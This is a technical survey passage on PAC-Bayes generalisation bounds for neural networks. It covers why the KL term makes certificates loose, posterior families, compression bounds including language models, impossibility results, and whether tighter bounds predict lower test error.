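In the MNIST run with a data-free prior and the quadratic objective, the KL term accounts for nearly all of the 22 percentage points between the certificate and the test error. The allowance for sampling the weights adds a quarter of a point, and the logarithmic term, log(2√n/δ)/n, adds about 0.02 points. The looseness of the closed-form bounds does not directly affect the certificate, because the certificate is computed by exact inversion.

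The KL term also makes the network underfit. The training error of this run was about 9%, whereas ordinary training can bring it close to zero on MNIST.

### A small charge on each of many weights

With a Gaussian posterior, the KL term is a sum over the weights. A weight adds 0.1 nat if its mean moves by 0.45 prior standard deviations, or if its noise shrinks to about 70% of the prior scale. The MNIST network has about 800,000 weights. If each added 0.1 nat, the sum would be 80,000 nats, or 1.33 nats for each of the 60,000 examples. Even with no training errors, the exact inversion would then give an error bound of 1 − e^(−1.33), or 74%.

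On a two-class task, that is worse than learning nothing. Setting Q equal to the prior gives an error rate of about 50%, a KL term of zero and a certificate of about 51%. If these were the only two options, the prior would give the lower bound. The MNIST run instead ended at a compromise between them, with a KL term of 8,300 nats, or only 0.01 nat per weight.

Sometimes training ends where it began, with a KL term of zero, probably because the loss has almost no slope at the prior. A network with random, noisy weights produces nearly random outputs, and a small shift of the means hardly changes its average loss. If g is the slope of the loss for one weight, w the KL weight and s the prior scale, the mean moves by g·s²/w before the penalty balances the loss. Take s = 0.03, g = 0.001 and an untrained ten-class network with 50,000 examples. The quadratic objective's exchange rate is then 48,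 so w = 48/50,000 and the mean moves by 3% of the prior scale. With the exact inversion, the rate is 15 and the mean moves by 10%. Whether the network starts to learn depends on whether the slope grows during these first small steps.

García-Pérez and colleagues observed this collapse on CIFAR-10. The table shows the three of their networks that learned something with a data-free prior. They trained all three by minimising the exact inversion, corrected for the 0-1 loss. The last column gives the KL term divided by the number of weights.

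| Layers | Weights | Certificate | Training error (upper limit) | KL per example | KL per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9,946 | 0.738 | 0.587 | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 315,722 | 0.758 | 0.576 | 0.077 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 12,266 | 0.756 | 0.601 | 0.056 | 0.23 |

Larger networks than these ended with a KL term of zero and a vacuous certificate. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute this to the number of weights, because they think the KL term grows with the full dimension of the weight space while the solutions that training finds occupy far fewer dimensions. Their figures only partly support this. With 32 times as many weights, the four-layer network had a KL term only one and a half times as large and a certificate just two points worse. The five-layer network with 12,266 weights collapsed under the quadratic and RTS objectives, but the four-layer network with 315,722 weights did not.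 Depth seems to matter at least as much as size, perhaps because noise builds up from layer to layer.

In all three networks the training error, at nearly 60%, makes up most of the certificate. The bound is loose mainly because the KL term prevents the network from fitting the data.

### What the Gaussian family costs

Part of the KL term may come from restricting Q to Gaussians with independent weights, which can only approximate the best possible Q. For the λ objective with a fixed λ, the best Q is the Gibbs distribution. *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much lower the certificate would be with the Gibbs distribution.

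They needed samples from the Gibbs distribution and its KL divergence from the prior. They drew the samples with *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which treats the weight vector as a particle rolling over the loss surface. Each step gives the particle a random push, follows its path using gradients, and then accepts or rejects the end point so that, in the long run, the samples follow the Gibbs distribution.

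The KL divergence is harder, because it contains the normalising constant Z. With λ = 1,

KL(Q*||P) = −log Z − n·L̂(Q*), and −log Z = ∫ n·E_β[L̂] dβ, with β running from 0 to 1.

E_β is the average over a Gibbs distribution in which the data are weighted by β. This distribution is the prior at β = 0 and Q* at β = 1. Ujváry and colleagues ran separate chains for several values of β (seven for full MNIST) and added up the results with a rule that they show does not underestimate the integral.

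*Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations* (Ujváry, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis, gives the results for the full training sets. All the networks are small and fully connected, with data-free priors. The first task is to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Task | Weights | Certificate, Gaussian | Certificate, Gibbs | Test error, Gaussian | Test error, Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
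| Odd or even digits | 15,742 | 0.164 | 0.108 | 0.093 | 0.042 |
| MNIST at 14 × 14 pixels | 43,018 | 0.238 | 0.186 | 0.131 | 0.072 |
| MNIST | 118,282 | 0.229 | 0.176 | 0.120 | 0.069 |

Replacing the Gaussian with the Gibbs distribution lowers the certificate by five to six points on every task, but it lowers the test error by about as much. On full MNIST, the gap between certificate and test error is 10.9 points for the Gaussian and 10.7 for the Gibbs distribution. The Gaussian family therefore makes the network worse but has little effect on how loose the bound is. The Gibbs distribution has the larger KL term, 0.033 nats per example against 0.020, but its certificate is lower because it fits the data better.

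These figures are less certain than ordinary certificates. The thesis also gives 0.207 for the Gaussian on full MNIST, which would reduce the improvement to three points. The Gibbs certificates depend on the chains having converged, which diagnostics can support but not prove. Ujváry and colleagues therefore computed the limit in three ways, under different assumptions. On full MNIST the results were 0.127, 0.176 and 0.188, all below the Gaussian's value. In some settings the Gaussian had the better certificate for the surrogate loss, which should not happen if the Gibbs distribution is the minimiser. Ujváry suspects that the method overestimated the Gibbs distribution's KL term, in which case the true improvement is larger.

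The improvement was smaller with less data, only half a point on MNIST with 30,000 images. Ujváry also found that it was somewhat smaller for the two-layer networks than for the one-layer networks. Nobody has measured it for a network with millions of weights, where the chains would take far too long to run.

### Equivalent networks with different KL terms

The KL divergence compares distributions over weights, while the risk depends only on the functions that the networks compute. For example, multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive constant c and dividing the weights out of it by c changes the KL term but no prediction. If the squared incoming weights add up to A and the squared outgoing weights to C, their total after rescaling is c²A + C/c², which has a minimum of 2√(AC) at c = (C/A)^(1/4). With A = 100 and C = 1, the total falls from 101 to 20, and with a prior centred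 at zero, these weights' contribution to the mean part of the KL term falls in proportion.

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, worked out how much of the KL term one can remove in this way. Ideally, one would compare Q and P as distributions over functions rather than weights. This never makes the bound looser, because applying the same map to two distributions never increases their KL divergence (the *data-processing inequality*). But the resulting KL term is intractable, since it involves products of Gaussian weights along every path through the network, and different paths share weights. Rouchouse and colleagues instead look for the best fixed rescaling of every hidden unit. With a Gaussian prior centred at zero, there is exactly one best rescaling, and updating one unit at a time converges to it.

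In tests on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million weights and 86% test accuracy, the best rescaling typically cut the KL term to a quarter of its value and halved the bound. Some vacuous bounds fell below 1. The rescaling needs no statistical correction, because the theorem holds for every posterior Q and the rescaled Q makes the same predictions.

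Rouchouse and colleagues computed these bounds after training, and the saving from rescaling would mostly disappear if training had minimised the bound. Rescaling a Gaussian with independent weights gives another Gaussian with independent weights, so if a rescaling could lower the KL term, Q would not yet minimise the objective. Gradient descent on the bound therefore already searches for the best rescaling. The remaining symmetry is that hidden units can be reordered. Dziugaite and Roy's limit on the saving from reordering is 3,240 nats for a layer of 600 units, or 0.05 nats per MNIST example, and it applies only to priors that treat all orderings alike.

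### What the impossibility results rule out

Several theorems limit how tight bounds of this kind can be. They do not prove that PAC-Bayes cannot work for neural networks, though people sometimes cite them as proof of this.

Foong and colleagues (2021) proved a lower limit on the average certificate that any bound in a general PAC-Bayes family, which includes the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, can give. This limit amounts to the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without its log(2√n) term. For 30 examples, no training errors, a KL term of zero and δ = 0.05, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 16.4% and the lower limit is 9.5%, so a better theorem could tighten the bound considerably. For 60,000 examples, log(2√n)/n is only 0.0001 nats, so a sharper theorem from this family would do almost nothing for large networks, whose looseness comes from the KL term.

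*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) examines bounds that must hold for all the classifiers a training algorithm might return.

1. Take 100 training examples from two classes. Each input has a signal of length 1, which points one way for one class and the opposite way for the other, and 40,000 dimensions of random noise with a squared length of about 200.
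2. Add up the inputs, with a minus sign for the second class, and use the sum as the weights of a linear classifier.
3. On a new example, the score in favour of the right class is 100 from the signal, give or take 10 from the noise, so the classifier almost never errs.
4. Now reverse the noise in every training input. The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original, but its scores are 100 − 200 = −100, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

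A bound that holds for typical datasets must also hold for the reversed dataset. The classifier misclassifies every point in the reversed dataset but has a risk near zero, so the bound must allow for a gap of almost 1. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network trained to separate two concentric spheres.

The argument also applies to the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem with a data-free prior, because that theorem holds for all Q at once and limits the gap in both directions. If Q has a risk of 1% and misclassifies all the reversed examples, then K must be at least log(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats per example, so the certificate is at least 99%, whatever the prior.

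There are three ways around this. Q can be noisy enough to stop misclassifying the reversed examples, though it may then be a worse classifier. The prior can also learn from part of the data, so that Q depends little on the rest. The third way, from *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020), is to bound the risk of a simpler surrogate classifier that is statistically tied to the trained one, and then bound the difference in risk between the two. This gives a useful bound for an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. Nagarajan and Kolter's example is also artificial. It proves that some networks that generalise well have no tight bound of this type, but leaves open whether networks trained on photographs are among them.

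Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, studied an even simpler task, finding a threshold on a line that separates two classes. A handful of examples is enough to learn it. Yet they proved that for every algorithm that learns such thresholds, some data distribution makes the PAC-Bayes bound arbitrarily large. The proof needs an astronomically large set of possible inputs. If the inputs are 32-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all 2³² thresholds gives a KL term of at most 22.2 nats. With 1,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the bound then certifies an error rate of at most 2.9%. The theorem therefore rules out a PAC-Bayes proof that thresholds are learnable for every distribution, but not tight certificates on actual datasets. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, removed even the theoretical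 obstacle by letting the prior depend on a pool that mixes the training examples with equally many unseen ones.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a network is large enough to fit any labels, no bound that depends only on the training set and the trained network can be tight for every algorithm and every distribution. A network that fits its training data perfectly could be right everywhere else under one distribution and mostly wrong outside the training set under another. With the same training set and network, the bound has the same value in both cases, and because it must be valid in the second, it is loose in the first. Bounds that also take the algorithm into account face a trade-off, since an algorithm that does well on certain distributions has no bound that is tight on all of them.

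The prior in a PAC-Bayes bound favours some networks over others, so the bound can be tight on data that those networks fit and loose on random labels, as in Dziugaite and Roy's experiment. The theorem rules out a bound that is tight without favouring any kind of data.

### Priors that favour short descriptions

A different prior avoids the sum over weights. Each network is written as a string of bits in some fixed code, and a network whose string has b bits gets prior probability 2^(−b). This is the earlier case of a finite list of classifiers, with more weight on shorter descriptions. If Q puts all its probability on one network, the KL term is b·log 2, or 0.69 nats per bit, and the certificate covers that network instead of a randomised one.

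An ordinary network takes far too many bits to describe for the bound to be tight. At 32 bits per weight, 800,000 weights come to about 300 nats per MNIST training example. If 1,000 numbers of 4 bits each could describe the same network, the KL term would be 2,773 nats, or 0.046 per example. With a training error of 2% and δ = 0.05, the bound on the true error would then be 9.4%.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed trained networks by removing weights and rounding the rest. Their upper bound on the error of an ImageNet network was 96.5%, only slightly better than the 99.9% error of guessing among 1,000 classes.

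Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, shortened the description before training began. They wrote the weights as

weights = initial weights + A·z,

where A is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of trainable numbers. Anyone can regenerate the initial weights and A from a random seed, so only z needs describing. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces the approach back to Zhou and colleagues and describes how Lotfi and colleagues added a *universal prior*, which gives simple networks more probability under any reasonable code. They also rounded z to a few levels that were themselves learned.

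With data-free priors, Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 bounds on test error were 11.6% on MNIST and about 58% on CIFAR-10. The 2025 preprint by García-Pérez and colleagues describes its CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks, but the 2022 bound is both earlier and tighter. Neither Lotfi's group nor Zhou's minimised a PAC-Bayes bound by gradient descent. Both trained on the ordinary loss and then used the bound to certify the result. Lotfi's group also used it to choose the length of z and the number of levels.

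These certificates hold only for the compressed network. *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura, 2019) explains why they are difficult to extend to the original. This requires knowing how much the two networks differ on new data, and a simple estimate of that difference depends again on the complexity of the original. The paper avoids this by considering only pairs of networks that are already close to each other, and it assumes that the weight matrices have nearly low rank. The result describes how the bound scales with width, depth and sample size, and is not a training objective.

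### Bounds for language models

Only the compression approach has been extended to language models, which predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word). The standard theorem does not apply to this task because cross-entropy has no upper limit and the tokens of a text are not independent.

*Prediction smoothing* bounds the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of the uniform distribution. If a tenth of the probability is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, the loss cannot exceed log(500,000), or 13.1 nats. In a 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues handled the dependence between tokens by treating whole documents as the independent examples. They obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models by combining the subspace method with LoRA, which trains only a low-rank change to each weight matrix. In a second paper that year, they used Azuma's inequality, which allows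 each token to depend on the ones before it, so every token counts as a data point.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) drops the subspace and rounds the weights of an ordinarily trained model to 4 bits, so each weight adds 2.77 nats to the penalty. Under the common rule of thumb of training on about 20 tokens per weight, the penalty is 0.14 nats per token at any model size. The rest of the bound depends on how much the loss varies from token to token and how much accuracy is lost to rounding, and both fall as models grow. The bound therefore gets tighter with scale, provided the data grow with the model.

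A 4-bit code does badly when models grow but the data stay fixed. With 2 billion tokens, its penalty is 0.14 nats per token for a model with 100 million weights and 1.4 for one with a billion. *Requential Coding* (2026) uses a far shorter code, which compresses a model with the help of training data that the model itself generates. For models of various sizes, each trained once over 2 billion tokens, the resulting bound improved with model size, as did the test loss. Even assuming that rounding loses no accuracy, the 4-bit method was competitive only for small models trained for a long time. The requential bound applies to a student model distilled from the original.

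In both cases the bound was computed only after training. Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds exist for large models, but no one has trained a large language model by minimising one.

### Bounds that leave the trained network unchanged

Two recent papers present bounds for ordinary trained networks, with no noise or compression. Both compute the bound after training, and neither bound holds up.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divide the input space into 200 cells and count the training images in each. Their bound on the risk is the training error plus a penalty calculated from these counts. They applied it to 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 645 million weights. The bounds ranged from 40% to 56% when the cells were placed randomly, and most were about ten percentage points lower when the cells were fitted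 to the ImageNet validation images.

The penalty in Than and Phan's formula does not depend on the network. With randomly placed cells, the bound is always the training error plus 36.65 percentage points. A large network that memorised all 1.28 million training images with random labels would have zero training error and a true error of 99.9%, but the cell counts would not change, so the formula would still bound its true error below 37%. The theorem assumes only independent examples and a bounded loss, and this case satisfies both, so the theorem cannot be correct as stated. The flaw is probably in a step that treats the trained network as fixed while averaging over training sets, which is the mistake that the KL term exists to correct. A valid guarantee is also easy to get from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For a network with a validation error of 23.9%, the held-out Chernoff bound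 is 24.3%, while Than and Phan's formula gives 49.8%.

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) places the prior on data distributions instead of weights. It uses a *Dirichlet process*, a probability distribution whose draws are themselves distributions. Training maps each data distribution to a set of weights, so a prior and a posterior over data distributions give a prior and a posterior over networks. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the distributions over networks is at most the KL divergence between the distributions over data, which does not depend on the number of weights.

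The divergence between the two Dirichlet processes is infinite, because a draw from the posterior gives positive probability to the exact training images, while a draw from the prior, which has a uniform base distribution, gives each of them probability zero. Vashishtha instead computes a divergence over 256 cells, which is finite because merging points into cells discards information. This divergence is smaller than the full one, so it is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the divergence between the networks.

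The published certificates for six MNIST networks, with 7,850 to 4.2 million weights, run from 8.8% to 16.1%, and each is the training error plus 8.70 points. Random labels are again a counterexample, because the largest network could memorise them and receive a certificate of about 9% with a true error of 90%. Vashishtha's comparison is also unfair to ordinary weight-space bounds, which reach 947%, because it uses versions with a wide prior centred at zero and no optimisation. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got a bound of 21.7% on MNIST by minimising it, using a convolutional network and a data-free prior.

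## Does a tighter bound mean lower test error?

Researchers have compared certificates with test errors across training objectives, across hyperparameter settings for one objective, and across networks trained in the ordinary way. The results differ because a certificate adds a KL penalty to the training error, and in most of these experiments test error tracked the training error and had little relation to the penalty.

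### Seven data-free runs of the same network

Pérez-Ortiz et al. and García-Pérez et al. trained the same fully connected MNIST network with a data-free prior. The table lists their runs in order of the KL term. "Weighted sum" is the Bayes by Backprop objective, L̂ + η·KL/n. Errors are percentages, and training errors are for the randomised network except in the ERM row.

| Objective | Runs by | KL per example | Training error | Certificate | Test error, randomised network | Test error, mean network |
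|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | García-Pérez and colleagues | 0.033 | 30.1 | 42.5 | 29.2 | 14.1 |
| Exact inversion | García-Pérez and colleagues | 0.052 | 20.7 | 35.6 | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| RTS | García-Pérez and colleagues | 0.065 | 17.4 | 33.5 | 16.3 | 9.6 |
| Classic | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 0.081 | 15.3 | 33.0 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| Quadratic | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 0.138 | 9.5 | 31.6 | 9.2 | 5.6 |
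| λ | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 0.186 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| Weighted sum | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 0.686 | 2.4 | 55.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| ERM | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | – | 0.1 | – | – | 1.5 |

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got the tightest certificate with the quadratic objective, but the resulting randomised network made three times as many test errors as the one trained with the weighted sum, which had by far the loosest certificate. In García-Pérez and colleagues' runs, the tightest certificate came with the lowest test error.

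Both results follow from how the test error and the certificate change with the KL term. The test error falls with every increase in the KL term, for both the randomised network and the mean network. The certificate falls only until the KL term reaches about 0.14 nats per example, and then it rises. García-Pérez and colleagues' runs all stopped before that minimum, in the range where moving further from the prior improves the fit by more than the extra KL adds to the bound. Training on the weighted sum ended far beyond the minimum.

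Unlike the certificate, the test error does not turn upwards, because these networks hardly overfit. In all seven runs with a KL term, the randomised network's test error is within 1.2 percentage points of its training error, and it exceeds the training error only in the weighted-sum run. The certificate still allows for a gap of 12 to 53 points.

The table's figures give a rough estimate of how much the bound overweights the KL term here, although neither group reports one. At the end point of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' quadratic run, a 0.01 increase in K improves the certificate only if the training error falls by at least 0.68 points. Between that run and the weighted-sum run, the KL term grew by 0.55 nats per example, while the gap between test and training error grew by about 0.9 points, or 0.016 points per 0.01 nats. The bound therefore weights the KL term about forty times as heavily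 as these runs would justify. That factor could easily be half or twice as large, since sampling error alone can shift each test error by 0.3 points.

The certificate also changes little near its minimum. The KL term more than doubles and the test error halves from the classic run to the λ run, but the certificate stays between 31.6% and 33.0%. A one-percentage-point difference between certificates in this range is almost no evidence of which network has the lower test error.

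Tuning probably made the gap between the objectives look smaller than it is. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues selected the weighted-sum runs by certificate too, and they note that other settings of η sometimes gave lower test errors than the ones they published. Even so, the weighted sum's mean network had a test error of 1.7%, close to ERM's 1.5%, a difference of 20 images out of 10,000. With their convolutional architecture, its test error was 0.88%, against 0.92% for ERM.

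The same pattern appears with Laplace distributions over the weights of the convolutional network, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussians. The λ objective had a looser certificate than the classic one (25.4% against 24.9%) but less than half its test error (4.6% against 10.1%). The weighted sum again had the loosest certificate, 44.9%, and the lowest test error, 1.4%. On CIFAR-10 with data-dependent priors, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared the four objectives in six combinations of network and prior. In all six, the looser an objective's certificate, the lower its test error.

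A heavy KL weight should help more when many labels are wrong. A network that fits random labels on ten classes has a true error of 90%, so by the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem it needs a KL of at least 2.1 nats per example to reach a training error of 2.4%. The weighted-sum run reached that error with 0.69 nats per example, which rules out memorisation even though its certificate is 55%. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have few wrong labels, so preventing memorisation gains little there. The penalty does work as a regulariser, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues saw no overfitting even after about 1,000 passes of training on the bound.

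### Hyperparameters for a single objective

The best evidence that the certificate can guide training comes from more than 600 runs by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. They trained the four-layer convolutional network on a tenth of MNIST with the quadratic objective and a data-dependent prior, varying the prior scale, the dropout rate, and the learning rate and momentum for both the prior and the posterior. Runs with a lower certificate clearly tended to have a lower test error. The relationship was strongest between the 0-1 certificate and the test error of the randomised network, and weaker for the mean network, which the certificate does not cover. They also varied the depth and width of a fully connected network with fixed hyperparameters, and the test error rose roughly in line with the certificate. Because of these results, they tuned their later runs by certificate.

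Most of this probably comes from the data-dependent prior. With a prior trained on half of the full MNIST training set, the KL term of this network was almost zero, so the train-test-split objection applies. Suppose the prior is trained on half of the 6,000 images and the KL term is zero. With δ = 0.025, errors of 2%, 5% and 10% on the remaining 3,000 images give certificates of 3.2%, 6.8% and 12.4% respectively. Ranking runs by certificate would give the same order as ranking them by error on those images, so a plain validation set would have worked equally well for choosing between them.

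Three of the six hyperparameters also apply only to the prior, which comes from ordinary training with dropout on the first part of the data. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect how well that training went.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used only a tenth of the data so that the runs would differ more in test error. A correlation over a wide range of test errors mostly reflects the difference between bad settings and good ones. Choosing among good settings is harder, and the seven data-free runs suggest that the certificate is a poor guide for that choice.

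Whether a tighter bound goes with lower test error also depends on which hyperparameter varies. A better learning rate lowers the training error without necessarily raising the KL term, so it improves both the certificate and the test error. Reducing the KL weight lowers the test error but loosens the certificate, as with the KL attenuating trick. Choosing the KL weight with the best certificate therefore gives a network that underfits.

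Meggison and colleagues found a similar correlation on a different task. They ran over 400 experiments on CIFAR-10, training networks with 4, 9 or 13 layers to pick out the image that matches a given one. The priors were trained on 20% of the data. For every tuple size from three to six, runs with lower certificates tended to have higher test accuracy. The certificates probably bound the surrogate loss, but a bound on one loss can still be useful for ranking networks by another.

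### Networks from ordinary training

After ordinary training, which minimises no bound, one can compute the quantities in a PAC-Bayes bound and check whether they predict which networks generalise better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues did this for over 10,000 networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), the study mentioned earlier. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for all 2,187 combinations. The other networks came from repeats and from a second dataset, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They trained each network until its cross-entropy reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone would predict much of the difference in generalisation.

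For each of more than 40 measures, they tested whether it ranked networks in the same order as the *generalisation gap*, the test error minus the training error. Their score compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, then averages the results over all seven hyperparameters. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. Because the other hyperparameters are held fixed, a measure based only on a network's depth would score just 0.11, compared with 0.362 in a plain rank correlation over all the networks.

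For the PAC-Bayes measure, they centred a Gaussian on the trained weights and found the largest noise that kept the training error at or below 10%. The measure grows with the ratio of the weight norm to this noise. The table gives the scores of this measure and three others for each hyperparameter. "Scaled sharpness" uses the worst perturbation instead of random noise and scales the perturbation to the size of each weight.

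| Hyperparameter that varies | PAC-Bayes formula | Scaled sharpness | Distance from initial weights | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.705 | 0.762 | −0.718 | 0 |
| Weight decay | 0.564 | 0.741 | −0.669 | 0 |
| Depth | 0.546 | 0.824 | 0.526 | −0.909 |
| Batch size | 0.526 | 0.570 | −0.317 | 0 |
| Optimiser | 0.341 | 0.297 | −0.214 | 0 |
| Dropout | −0.076 | 0.148 | −0.833 | 0 |
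| Width | −0.086 | 0.269 | −0.166 | −0.171 |
| Average | 0.360 | 0.516 | −0.341 | −0.154 |

The PAC-Bayes formula predicted the generalisation gap well when the learning rate, weight decay, depth or batch size changed, but not at all when dropout or width changed. Scaled sharpness did best overall. Its average is slightly above the 0.487 that Jiang and colleagues got by adding random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points to each network's true gap and ranking the networks by the result.

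Distance from the initial weights has negative scores, which means that networks whose weights had moved further usually had a smaller gap. This is a problem for data-free priors centred on the initial weights, because the KL term then grows with that distance. Moving further need not cause the smaller gap. For example, more dropout reduces the gap and also seems to make the weights move further. But a penalty on distance still discourages the movement that goes with good settings of hyperparameters such as dropout.

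Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. A measure can do well on average and still mispredict the effect of a particular change every time, whereas a theory of generalisation should hold for each change it covers. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes, with ten random seeds per setting. For pairs of settings that differed in only one respect, they counted how often each of 24 measures wrongly predicted whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink.

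Each of the 24 measures made the wrong prediction for all seeds on at least one pair of settings. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, though some norm-based ones increased with more data in small networks. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did well when the depth went from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures on depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted strongly.

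Part of the disagreement with Jiang and colleagues comes from noise. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded pairs of networks whose gaps were too close to tell apart, which left only 328 of the 4,000 pairs that differed in width. Width made little difference to the gap in these networks, so a score for width that includes all the pairs mostly reflects noise.

Under the worst-case criterion, one bad pair is enough to fail a measure. That strictness suits a theory meant to explain generalisation, but a measure that is right nine times out of ten would still be useful for choosing hyperparameters. Some PAC-Bayes measures did hold up across a large share of the pairs. However, the later *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

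These studies give only indirect evidence about training on a bound. Their networks all fit the training data almost perfectly, so any difference in test error between them is a difference in the gap between training and test error. Networks trained on a bound differ mainly in how well they fit the training data, as the seven data-free runs did, and a correct ranking of gaps gives no information about that fit.

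A quantity can also predict the gap without controlling it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of the support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The length of its weight vector gives a bound on its risk. But doubling the weights after training doubles the bound without changing any predictions, so the length reflects how the data and the algorithm interacted and does not itself affect the risk.

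Jiang and colleagues give two more reasons why using a measure as a regulariser is a poor way to test the measure. The extra term can make optimisation harder, so that training never reaches a low value of the measure. Gradient descent may also keep the measure low without the extra term, in which case adding the term changes little. If minimising a PAC-Bayes bound fails to lower test error, that is therefore weak evidence against the theory behind the bound, although it is good evidence about the training method.

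### A bound for unbounded losses

The strongest results for training on a bound come from Zhang and colleagues, whose 2023 method almost matches well-tuned ordinary training. They blame two features of the older methods for their high test errors. One is the clipping of the cross-entropy to a fixed range. The other is a prior scale that one has to search for. Their bound avoids both:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + (KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ))/(γn) + γ·M(s).

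Here the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, s is the prior scale, and γ is a positive number from a range fixed in advance. M(s) replaces the assumption that the loss is bounded. It is a number for which

average of exp(γ·(L(w) − loss of w on one example)) ≤ exp(γ²·M(s))

for every γ in the range, where the average runs over networks w drawn from the prior and over examples. For small γ, M(s) is about half the variance of the loss from one example to the next. The cross-entropy on a badly misclassified example can be enormous, but it enters with a minus sign and only makes the exponential smaller. Since the loss is never negative, the exponent can't exceed γ·L(w), so a suitable M(s) exists under mild conditions.

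However, the proof has a gap. It multiplies the inequality over the n training examples as if it held for each network, but it holds only on average over the prior. The average of an n-th power can be far larger than the n-th power of the average. If a minority of the networks under the prior have much more variable losses than the rest, a Q that concentrates on them can violate the bound with probability greater than δ. The formula would be valid if M(s) covered every network the prior can produce. The experiments support using the current formula as a training objective, but not for certifying test error.

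The term M(s) can be estimated before training. Zhang and colleagues draw ten networks from the prior at each of several scales, compute the smallest valid M from their losses on the training data, and interpolate between the scales. For given Q and s, the best γ then has a formula,

γ* = √( (KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ)) / (n·M(s)) ),

which they clip to lie between 0.5 and 10.

The KL weight in this objective is 1/(γn) relative to unscaled cross-entropy, so its temperature in the Bayesian sense is T = 1/γ. Clipping keeps T between 0.1 and 2. The data-free runs of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had temperatures of 12 to 14, because their loss is cross-entropy divided by 11.5. This difference alone would make the new objective fit the training data much better, whatever the merits of the bound. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for why two older bounds for unbounded losses fail. The quantities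 that correspond to M in those bounds are much larger, which forces γ down, raises the KL weight and keeps the posterior close to the prior.

### Learning the prior scale, then dropping the KL term

The prior is centred on the initial weights μ₀, and its scale s is trainable, with either one value for the whole network or one per layer. If we ignore M(s), a layer's KL term is smallest when s² equals the average of (μ − μ₀)² + σ² over its weights. The scale therefore adapts to how far the layer's weights have moved and how much noise they tolerate, and M(s) makes it somewhat smaller. Training the scale replaces the grid search over prior scales.

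The bound needs a correction if the scale is chosen using the data. Zhang and colleagues cover the possible scales with a fine grid, as in a union bound, and add a term for the rounding. The correction is proportional to the number of trainable scales divided by n and grows only logarithmically with the number of weights, so it stays small for a network with a few dozen layers trained on 50,000 images.

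The first of the two training stages described earlier minimises the bound over the means, the noise and the prior scales for 500 passes over the data. The second stage drops the KL term and runs only if the network does not yet fit the training data. The mean network then makes the predictions.

After the second stage, the network is no longer at a minimum of the bound. One could still evaluate the bound for the final Q, but it would be looser and would not cover the mean network. Like a larger KL term in the seven data-free runs, the second stage improves the fit but weakens the guarantee. Training and test accuracy were almost equal during the first stage, and the gap opened in the second. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for tighter bounds that would make the first stage last longer.

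### How it compares with other bounds and with ordinary training

The table gives the mean network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues copied the figures for the quadratic, λ and classic objectives from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' experiments with priors trained on 70% of the data. The sub-Gaussian bound is an older bound for unbounded losses. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with it using the same two stages as for their own bound.

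| Objective | 9 layers | 13 layers | 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 78.3% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
| Quadratic | 78.6% | 84.5% | 85.3% |
| λ | 79.4% | 84.5% | 85.5% |
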